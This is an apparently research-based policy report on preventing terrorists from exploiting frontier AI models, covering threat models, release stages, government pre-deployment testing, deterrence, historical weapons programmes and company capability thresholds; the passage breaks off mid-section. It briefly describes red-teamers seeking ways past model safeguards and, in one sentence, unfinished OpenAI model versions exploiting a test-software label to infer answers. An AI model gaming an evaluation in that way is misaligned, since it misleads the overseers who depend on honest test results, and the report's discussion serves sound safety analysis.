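# Keeping advanced AI capabilities from terrorists: threat models and government security testing

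## What the terms mean and how an AI model reaches its users

Advanced AI models can write software, find flaws in computer systems and work through problems in biology and chemistry. These abilities could also help someone break into a network or make a weapon. Governments and AI companies worry that terrorists and other attackers without state backing could use AI to do harm that once required a state's resources. One proposal is a law requiring developers to submit their strongest models to government testers before release. Some developers already let government bodies test their models by agreement, and the debate is largely about whether to make such testing compulsory. The terms used in this debate come partly from arms control and partly from computer security.

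### Attackers without a state

A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's authority. The term is well established in arms control. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, which the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines as any "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Security Council preferred this wording to the narrower "terrorist". It covers a smuggler who sells weapons material purely for profit, but not an army officer following orders.

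Non-state attackers differ in their aims and resources. Terrorist groups use or threaten violence for political, religious or ideological ends, and a few have wanted mass casualties. A group can pool money, divide up the work and recruit people with technical training, though each extra member increases the risk that someone will talk to the police. A lone attacker may share a group's beliefs or act on a private grievance, but usually has only their own skills, savings and spare time. Criminal gangs mostly want money. Some can afford to hire specialists, but mass killing rarely makes money, so the main concerns about gangs are fraud, extortion and cyberattacks.

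These types are rough, and real cases can fit more than one, since armed groups often fund themselves through crime. The types still matter for judging AI because a model may supply what an attacker lacks. A lone attacker may lack expertise or a knowledgeable colleague, while a gang that already employs skilled hackers would gain speed and scale. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of two versions of one model, singled out people who could profit from cyberattacks as likely to try to get around the company's protections.

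Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. The UN uses the word for weapons, the means of delivering them and related materials. With AI, know-how or working software may be what spreads. If a model enabled an unskilled gang to carry out an intrusion that had previously required an intelligence agency, that would be proliferation, even though no physical object had changed hands.

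### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one when it came out in 2025 but no longer is. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier as a moving boundary set by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training computing power. A law needs a more precise definition than a survey of the field does, and US officials have tried more than one. A 2023 executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The newer Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified threshold of cyber ability.

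The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. Anyone who downloads the weights of Meta's Llama 4, for example, can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for a new purpose. Weights can also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that security at some developers might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

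Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. For example, when a user asks Claude Fable 5 about most topics in biology or chemistry, a separate screening system called a classifier passes the request to an older and less capable model. Anthropic tuned its classifiers to be cautious, and at launch they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Other safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it.

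Trained refusals are safeguards built into the model's weights, while classifiers and account monitoring run on the company's servers. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without the classifiers or monitoring, and can then train it to stop refusing.

A threat model describes who might attack, with what skills and resources, by what route and with what result. One example is a lone attacker with basic programming skills who uses a chatbot to help write malicious software, gets into a water company's network and cuts off a town's supply. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the term "threat profile". In its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), it asks developers to write these profiles before training begins and to list the whole chain of tasks that leads to the harm. A model may help with only some of those tasks, and the rest may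 depend on equipment, materials or access that no chatbot can provide. The same ability can also belong to several profiles. NIST's example is the automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in quite different ways.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available resources, such as the internet. In a hypothetical study where 20 out of 100 novices complete an exercise using only the internet, and 30 out of 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift depends heavily on the baseline, so a model can answer a dangerous question correctly and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have found the same answer.

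Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that if officials compare each new model only with the last one, each release may look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially.

### From training to release

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, although a developer may skip some or stop partway.

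| Stage | Who can use the model | Can access still be withdrawn? | Where a test could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's research staff | Yes | On unfinished versions, during training |
| Use inside the company | Employees, sometimes a few outside experts | Yes | Before staff start using it for real work |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has vetted | Yes | Before the first outside access |
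| Public hosted service | Anyone the provider accepts as a user | Yes, but not what users have already learned | Before launch, and again after major changes |
| Release of the weights | Anyone who gets hold of a copy | No | Before release, the last chance to hold the model back |

Training has two main parts. Developers first expose the model to enormous amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Both parts can change what the model is able to do, so NIST recommends measuring dangerous capabilities during training, after training, and again when the model is built into a product.

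Next, the company often uses the model internally. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their public release, and a company might never release a model outside the company at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be used internally first.

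Outsiders see little of this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts it with medicine, where drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing, well before any sale. Reporting rules for AI have begun to appear. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that developers must file periodic reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, but they still describe outside oversight as limited. A terrorist has no ordinary way to reach a model at this stage, so the risks are theft and malicious employees.

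In the third stage, the developer gives access to chosen outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to companies that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The launch partners included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations, and later added about 150 more. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

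Partner access can continue alongside a public release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organisations that differs from the publicly available Fable 5.2 only in its safeguards.

At the public stage, the developer chooses between two routes. With a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests through an app or their own software. The provider can refuse customers, add safeguards quickly or switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 because new US export controls barred foreign nationals from using the model and the company could not check nationality in real time. The government had imposed the controls three days after the model's release. Service resumed on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

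After a withdrawal of this kind, users still have the answers they already received. Some may also have used a large number of those answers to train their own model. Bengio and colleagues say this technique, called distillation, can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even when the original weights never leave the developer.

The other route is to publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly because they can study and adapt a system they could not afford to train. But the developer cannot undo the release. Removing the files from a hosting website will stop many casual users, but copies saved elsewhere will still work, and the developer cannot make anyone install a safer version. NIST suggests that developers first offer a model as a hosted service, watch how people use it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights.

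"Pre-deployment testing" usually means examining a model before its release to users outside the developer, and this report uses the term in that sense. But in most of the cases that *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined, the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. The definition affects when a rule applies. A rule triggered by public release would not have applied to Claude Mythos Preview when it went to partners in April 2026, because Anthropic was not offering it to the public. A rule triggered by any outside access would have applied then, and one triggered by internal use would have applied earlier. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that current agreements between companies and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, allow evaluations both before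 and after public release.

### Testing what a model can do, and testing whether its safeguards hold

Government testers may want to know what a model can do with its safeguards off, or whether the safeguards hold against someone determined to defeat them. NIST's guidelines treat these as separate exercises, and testers can infer little about one from a good result in the other.

Capability testing tries to measure the most a model can do. Testers adjust their instructions, connect the model to useful software and sometimes train it further to get its best performance, a process known as elicitation. If real attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, NIST advises taking that gap into account when interpreting the results. Active safeguards would distort the measurement, because a model that refuses every question in a biology exam gets the same zero as one that has no knowledge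 of biology.

A red team is a group of people who test safeguards by playing the attacker. They receive a harmful goal, or a harmless stand-in for one, and try to reach it despite the safeguards. NIST recommends comparing the team's expertise, time and resources with those of the attacker in the threat model, and finding the minimum access the team needs to succeed. The result depends heavily on who does the testing. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a general-purpose way to bypass its safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window.

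Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, offered to the public with cyber safeguards, so the score is also a fair guide to what a member of the public could get from Fable if those safeguards failed completely. The score doesn't measure how likely such a failure is.

The weight each answer deserves depends on the form of release. If a model has no dangerous abilities, the strength of its safeguards hardly matters for this purpose. If it has them and the developer plans a hosted service, most of the safety case rests on the safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, the capability result matters far more, because users can remove the safeguards. The 2023 US definition followed similar logic and covered a model with dangerous abilities even if users received the model with safeguards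 attached.

Neither answer lasts indefinitely. Attackers may find better ways to use a model after its release, so NIST suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate beforehand and the risk they expect from its real-world use. Safeguards can change even faster. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier, and CAISI had tested both the old and new protections. Anthropic has since promised that whenever a new model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners access to the model and its safeguards before broad release.

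## Why terrorists are treated as a separate proliferation problem

There are three main arguments for treating terrorists as a separate proliferation problem. First, fear of retaliation does much to keep governments from using their worst weapons, but it deters terrorists less. Second, groups that wanted to cause mass casualties have mostly lacked the skill to do so, and a tool that supplies that skill could remove their main obstacle. Third, the more people have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will use it.

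### The limits of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading a potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. This works only if the victim can identify the attacker and threaten something the attacker values. Both are usually possible with states, which have cities, armies, leaders who want to stay in power, and territory they cannot move out of reach. A cell of five people has no territory to threaten, may leave no clear trail, and may include members who expect to die in the attack.

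Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base the national security policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* on a similar difference. They expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance, which works by influencing a state's intentions. They consider "rogue actors" less predictable, so they want governments to limit what those actors can do. Governments would track advanced AI chips and help protect model weights from theft, and companies would build in safeguards against misuse. Their rogue actors include small pariah states as well as terrorist groups, so the category is wider than the non-state actors of Resolution 1540. They also think rival governments could cooperate on this, because no government gains when such capabilities slip out of control. They cite as a precedent the American programme that helped contain Russia's unsecured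 uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse.

Identifying the attacker can be hard even after an attack. In October 2001, weeks after 9/11, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America" and helped convince President Bush that terrorists were using weapons of mass destruction. The FBI eventually decided that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher (Bergen, CTC Sentinel, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be even harder to trace, which could tempt attackers who expect to stay anonymous.

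Some terrorists can be deterred. At its height, Islamic State ruled more people than live in New York City, so it had territory and revenue to lose. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that groups that depend on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy have reason to avoid indiscriminate slaughter. If a group has a state sponsor, other states can threaten that sponsor. The argument for treating terrorists separately because they are hard to deter is therefore strongest for lone attackers and groups with apocalyptic aims, and weaker for the armed movements that carry out much of the world's terrorism.

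### Skill as the missing ingredient

Terrorists who have tried to make chemical or biological weapons since 9/11 have mostly produced poor ones. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the blasts were killing people and the chlorine was not. The group's successor, Islamic State, had some 30,000 fighters and could tax and extort the population it ruled. Even so, the mustard gas it made between 2015 and 2017 was at relatively low concentrations, unlike the gas that armies used in the First World War. Plotters in Britain, Germany and India worked towards making ricin, a poison, but none of them used it.

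Bergen concludes that the barriers to entry were too high, but a lack of general education does not explain these groups' failure. In 2006 Bergen and Swati Pandey looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, all the masterminds had degrees, and engineering was the most popular subject. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog later studied 335 extremists, including jihadists and members of the far right and far left. Engineering was again the most popular subject, by a clear margin, among those who had attended university. Instead, the groups seem to have lacked people with experience of the particular kind of weapon. The worry about AI is that a model with expert knowledge could stand in for those people.

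The same record could also mean that most terrorists never much wanted exotic weapons. Guns and vehicles are easy to get and they work. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot dead 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax. The comparison is loose, since Ivins posted letters to particular journalists and politicians and may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. But it suggests why a group might ignore a capability that AI had put within its reach. According to *Profiling the WMD Terrorism Threat*, many experts expected imitators after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, while others expected terrorists to stay with conventional weapons. The second group has so far been closer to the truth.

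Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology could end this run of failures, partly because the heads of AI companies, not politicians, are now raising the alarm. On its own, that is weak evidence, because company leaders know what their models can do but have no special knowledge of why secret weapons programmes fail.

### More holders, more chances

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of the argument from numbers. Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Real bombs need material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If anyone could make a bomb, he argues, many cities would soon be destroyed, because any large population includes a few people who would want to destroy a city out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity.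 He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it "the apocalyptic residual".

If each of N holders has the same small, independent probability p of using a capability, the probability that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p were one in a million, for illustration, the chance of use would be about 1 in 111,000 with nine holders, nearly 10% with 100,000, and 63% with a million. The chance rises only because more people have the capability, not because anyone has become more violent.

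Real people do not act independently in this way. As Bostrom notes, one successful attack would give other people the idea, and that would raise the odds of further attacks. But many people who have the capability on paper could not carry out an attack, so the number who could may be far smaller than the number with access to a model.

The danger also depends on how destructive the weapon is. Bostrom imagines one that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He leaves open whether any such technology will ever exist. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the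 world is moving in that direction. Ćirković, an astronomer, accepts that the danger deserves serious discussion but would try to shrink the apocalyptic residual itself through deradicalisation.

How many actors gain an AI capability depends heavily on how the model is released. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them. Publication gives the capability to everyone, including the people most likely to use it, rather than to one state that already has such weapons and has much to lose.

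### Expected harm as a product of three factors

Kempkey and colleagues set out to learn whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers raise the risk of catastrophe as AI improves. For the part of the question that concerns terrorism they use a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does.

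An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. If terrorists make ten attempts a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per decade, or one a century. If AI doubled both the attempts and the chance of success, the expected number would be 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 per decade, or one every 25 years. The probability of at least one success in a decade would rise from just under 10% to about 33%. Expected harm would grow fourfold, or eightfold if each successful attack also did twice the damage.

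The number of attempts can also rise while the average chance of success falls. Suppose AI leaves the original ten attempts unchanged but encourages 20 more by people with little ability, each with a 0.1% chance of success. Attempts triple, but expected successes rise only from 0.1 to 0.12. A sharp increase in plots that involve a chatbot could therefore come with only a small increase in danger.

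Kempkey and colleagues examine three ways that conflict and AI together could raise the factors. In one, which they call capability transfer, fighters in war zones learn skills they couldn't download, such as how to use a weapon while someone is trying to stop them. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, though the attacks had begun to rise before those reports. So far the skills spread this way have been human ones, and there is no sign yet of AI capabilities spreading in the same way.

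The planning route is closest to the worry about chatbots. Unlike a printed manual, a human teacher can answer follow-up questions, but every conversation risks exposing the plot. A model can give some of the same help without involving another person. People have already used AI in planning attacks, but there is little evidence that it made those attacks more effective.

The third route is coordination between groups. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied militias. AI might shorten such work by handling communication and logistics, though nobody has observed this yet.

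The table gives their judgments. The phrase before each arrow is for the near term, and the phrase after it is for the future, as AI advances. The phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which a "realistic possibility" falls between "unlikely" and "likely or probable".

| Route | Will the attempt rate rise? | Will the success rate rise? | Will severity rise? | Confidence |
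|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability transfer from conflict zones | Unlikely → unlikely | Likely or probable → highly likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted attack planning | Realistic possibility → likely or probable | Realistic possibility → likely or probable | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Low |

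Overall, Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely or probable that more conflict of this kind would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They are judging only the direction of change, so "highly likely" in the table means they are confident the success rate will rise, whether from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 10%. Every entry also assumes that non-state actors get hold of sufficiently capable AI. The formula is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. For example, the view that terrorists prefer guns is a claim about the attempt rate, while the view that laboratory work is too hard for amateurs concerns the success rate.

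### What Aum Shinrikyo did with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what a rich and determined group can do. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and turned into a doomsday cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should bring on the apocalypse itself. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the most detailed study of its weapons programmes. According to CNAS (2011), the think tank that published the study, his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, draws on its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

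The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bergen writes that it recruited from among Japan's "best and brightest", while Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as operating with "limited expertise". Both descriptions can be fair, because the members Bleek describes were educated but working outside their own fields. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but had no practical experience with bacteria, which the programme needed. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

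The cult's biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread a toxin and then anthrax, but as far as anyone knows it harmed no one, and the authorities did not recognise the attempts as attacks. Its chemical programme was deadlier. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that sarin attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed a total of 20 people and made thousands ill. Thirteen of the dead were in Tokyo. This toll was terrible, but small given the cult's wealth, its years of work and its ambition to end the world.

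Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined" because the cult would have faced several other obstacles even if it had overcome the one that probably stopped it. Not all of them were scientific. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. Asahara's whims changed the programme's direction. Senior members who ran the projects exaggerated their progress to please him, according to Global Security Newswire's report on the Danzig study. Japanese police were "remarkably lax", but whenever they did act, the cult took fright and shelved its work. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a land fraud, it dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. Even a group that wanted the apocalypse responded to the risk of getting caught, which qualifies the idea that nothing deters such people.

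A knowledgeable adviser might have spared the cult some of its scientific errors, and a model might do the same today. It is harder to see how a model would have overcome the leader's whims, the inflated progress reports or the fear of the police. Aum's case therefore only partly supports the view that lack of skill was the main barrier.

The case is only partly reassuring. Bleek thinks that bungling explains as much of the failure as the inherent difficulty does, and that a later group might bungle less. The failures of a few incompetent groups are weak evidence about what a competent one could do. The cult also persisted, returning to biological weapons after failing with them, working on chemical weapons at the same time, and eventually finding a weapon that killed people. Danzig compares the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless and some are loaded.

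### The case that information is not the bottleneck

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that assessments of AI give too much weight to information. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she observes that people have warned since the 1980s that new biological technologies would soon let untrained people make weapons. People who give this warning assume that anyone who has the instructions can follow them.

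The argument depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot fully put into words. Individuals may not notice that they do a task in a particular way that matters, and knowledge held by a team tends to be lost when the team splits up. In the main example, a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant had trained staff and a state budget, and did not have to hide from the police, yet it needed five years to succeed. Scientists from the original institute had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years.

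Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI-generated instructions have the same limits as other instructions. A beginner cannot tell when they contain a serious mistake, and even perfect instructions do not give anyone laboratory skill. Turning an agent into a weapon takes several further stages, each of which needs different expertise, and a failure at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Secrecy makes this harder, because people learn such skills by working side by side and talking freely, which a covert group can't easily allow. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in Aum and South Africa's small state programme as in the large American and Soviet ones.

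Based on these findings, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours different remedies from those of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Export controls force a covert programme to piece together equipment that may not fit, and inspections can frighten its leaders into stopping work or destroying its stocks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI regulation should wait for evidence about what scientists can actually do with the tools.

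One reply is that AI differs from earlier sources of information. Kempkey and colleagues concede that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks. But unlike a manual, a model can respond when something goes wrong and adapt its advice to what the user has, which is part of what the visiting Soviet scientists did. A lone plotter can also keep a plan secret more easily, because consulting a model doesn't require trusting another person. This advantage is greatest with downloaded weights, because no provider monitors their use.

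Another reply is that laboratory work is changing. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes Roger Brent, and Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, who accept that some groups still face barriers such as access to the right facilities but write that "those barriers are falling apart". The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* is more cautious. It suggests that AI may not transform the risk but could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. In demonstrations, AI systems have already planned chemical experiments and run them on robotic equipment. Such systems could take over some of the hands-on work, although a terrorist group would still need access to the equipment.

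Neither reply fully answers the Soviet example, because both concern laboratory work, and much of the plant's difficulty came from getting a process to work at a new site. Controlled trials in which beginners attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model provide more direct evidence on the dispute than further historical argument.

The objection is also limited mainly to biology. Global Security Newswire reported that Danzig, speaking at the launch of the Aum study, said growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. The objection is even weaker for cyberattacks, because software can be copied perfectly and needs no laboratory, and people can use a finished program without much of the skill needed to write it.

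### Whether states are the larger danger

Many researchers think that terrorists are a distraction from a greater risk. Kempkey and colleagues report that work on AI and war deals almost exclusively with conflict between great powers, on the grounds that a clash between nuclear-armed states could do the most harm. History gives that view considerable support, since the two superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Bostrom describes a separate kind of vulnerability in which destruction gets no easier but a powerful state gains a reason to strike first. Ordinary motives could then lead to catastrophe, even if nobody wanted to destroy civilization.

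Fear of terrorists can also lead states to do great harm. The Bush administration invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Saddam Hussein might give al-Qaeda weapons of mass destruction, which he turned out not to have. According to Bergen, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Chemical and biological terrorism has killed a tiny fraction of that number. The war also helped bring together former Iraqi officials and al-Qaeda members in the group that later set off the chlorine bombs.

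Kempkey and colleagues found little support for the view that smaller conflicts matter much less than great-power war, because smaller conflicts can feed terrorism and draw in the great powers. They did not estimate the risk of great-power war, so their work cannot show which danger is larger. The broadest recent survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), cannot show this either. It asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over five years. The experts rated weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe, but that category covers anyone who deliberately uses AI to cause harm, from a terrorist to an army. Competitive racing between developers or states was also in the top five.

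State and terrorist proliferation also overlap, because states arm and train proxy groups. Historically, a state sponsor has been one of the few ways for a terrorist group to obtain materials and expertise beyond its own means. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* suggests that AI could offer such groups an alternative to a sponsor, though it notes that experts disagree about how much AI would help. If a downloaded model did replace a sponsor, governments would lose the leverage they get from being able to threaten the sponsoring state.

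The most practical reply to the states-first view is to compare how much a given measure can reduce each danger, without settling which is larger. A major power that cannot use one company's model can train its own or try to steal one. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could achieve security that would stop a superpower, and set the more modest goal of stopping well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees. A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, so its access depends largely on what developers release and how well they guard the rest. Controls at the point of release would therefore do little to reduce the danger from great powers, even if that danger is larger, but could do a good deal to reduce the danger from terrorists.

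## How much AI helps an unskilled attacker with biological or chemical weapons

Restricting a model's release protects people from terrorists only if the model offers help that terrorists could not easily get elsewhere. For biological and chemical weapons, the public evidence on whether models offer such help comes from AI companies' ratings of their own models and from studies comparing novices with and without AI. These ratings and studies seem to conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer models that they treat as able to help people with little training make a weapon, but in the largest laboratory trial, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

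### The companies' thresholds

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or restrictions apply. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the very rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon. In the formula for expected harm, a CB-1 model would mainly increase how many people try and succeed, while a CB-2 model would mainly increase the damage a successful attack could do.

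OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. A model is rated High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By that standard, even Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks would be borderline at most. To test for the Critical level, OpenAI asks models to predict the results of biological experiments. That skill would be more useful for designing a new agent than copying an existing one, so Critical is closer to CB-2 than to CB-1.

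A company can treat a model as having reached a threshold before it has proof. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a product that could operate a web browser on a user's behalf. It applied its High safeguards while admitting in its safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in this way. A High rating may therefore mean only that the company chose to be cautious.

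Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to company policy, so verdicts on CB-2 from before and after the revision may not mean quite the same thing.

### Where the newest models stand

Developers report their safety tests of a new model in a system card. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Mowshowitz's review of the new card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that Anthropic again decided against a CB-2 rating, and it agrees with the decision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the biology safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.2, as strong. Biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos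 itself.

Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which participants worked on demanding research problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, split evenly between two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. The model seems able to save a capable team weeks of reading and computing, but the team still has to supply much of the judgement about what would work.

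The results were modestly better than those of earlier models. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have triggered CB-2. He also doubts that this method would give warning before a model crossed the threshold.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, as High for biological and chemical capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that it deserves a Critical rating but is not confident. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes in biology, with no large improvement.

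Results for the previous model show how far apart OpenAI's two levels are. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for the High level with 156 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Scientists with doctorates based the questions on procedures they had used, and altered any published procedure so that the model could not simply recall the answer. Among 12 other experts who took the test, the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for the questions it refused.

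The same model fell short on all four tests for the Critical level. Its closest result was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, and on another test it scored 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI set these thresholds provisionally, with advice from outside experts, and expects to change them. They are educated guesses about where the danger begins, so scoring below them is limited reassurance. OpenAI also retired an older test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had used a label in the test software to infer how many options in each question were correct.

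Outside reviewers of Anthropic's published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but they questioned how Anthropic had come to that conclusion. It rested largely on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that in one automated test, the people the model was compared with had two to ten times its resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version to check for some other dangers, but it disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings.

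### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

The largest published trial of AI help with hands-on biology took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks imitate the process of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would finish all three of the tasks that formed the core of that process.

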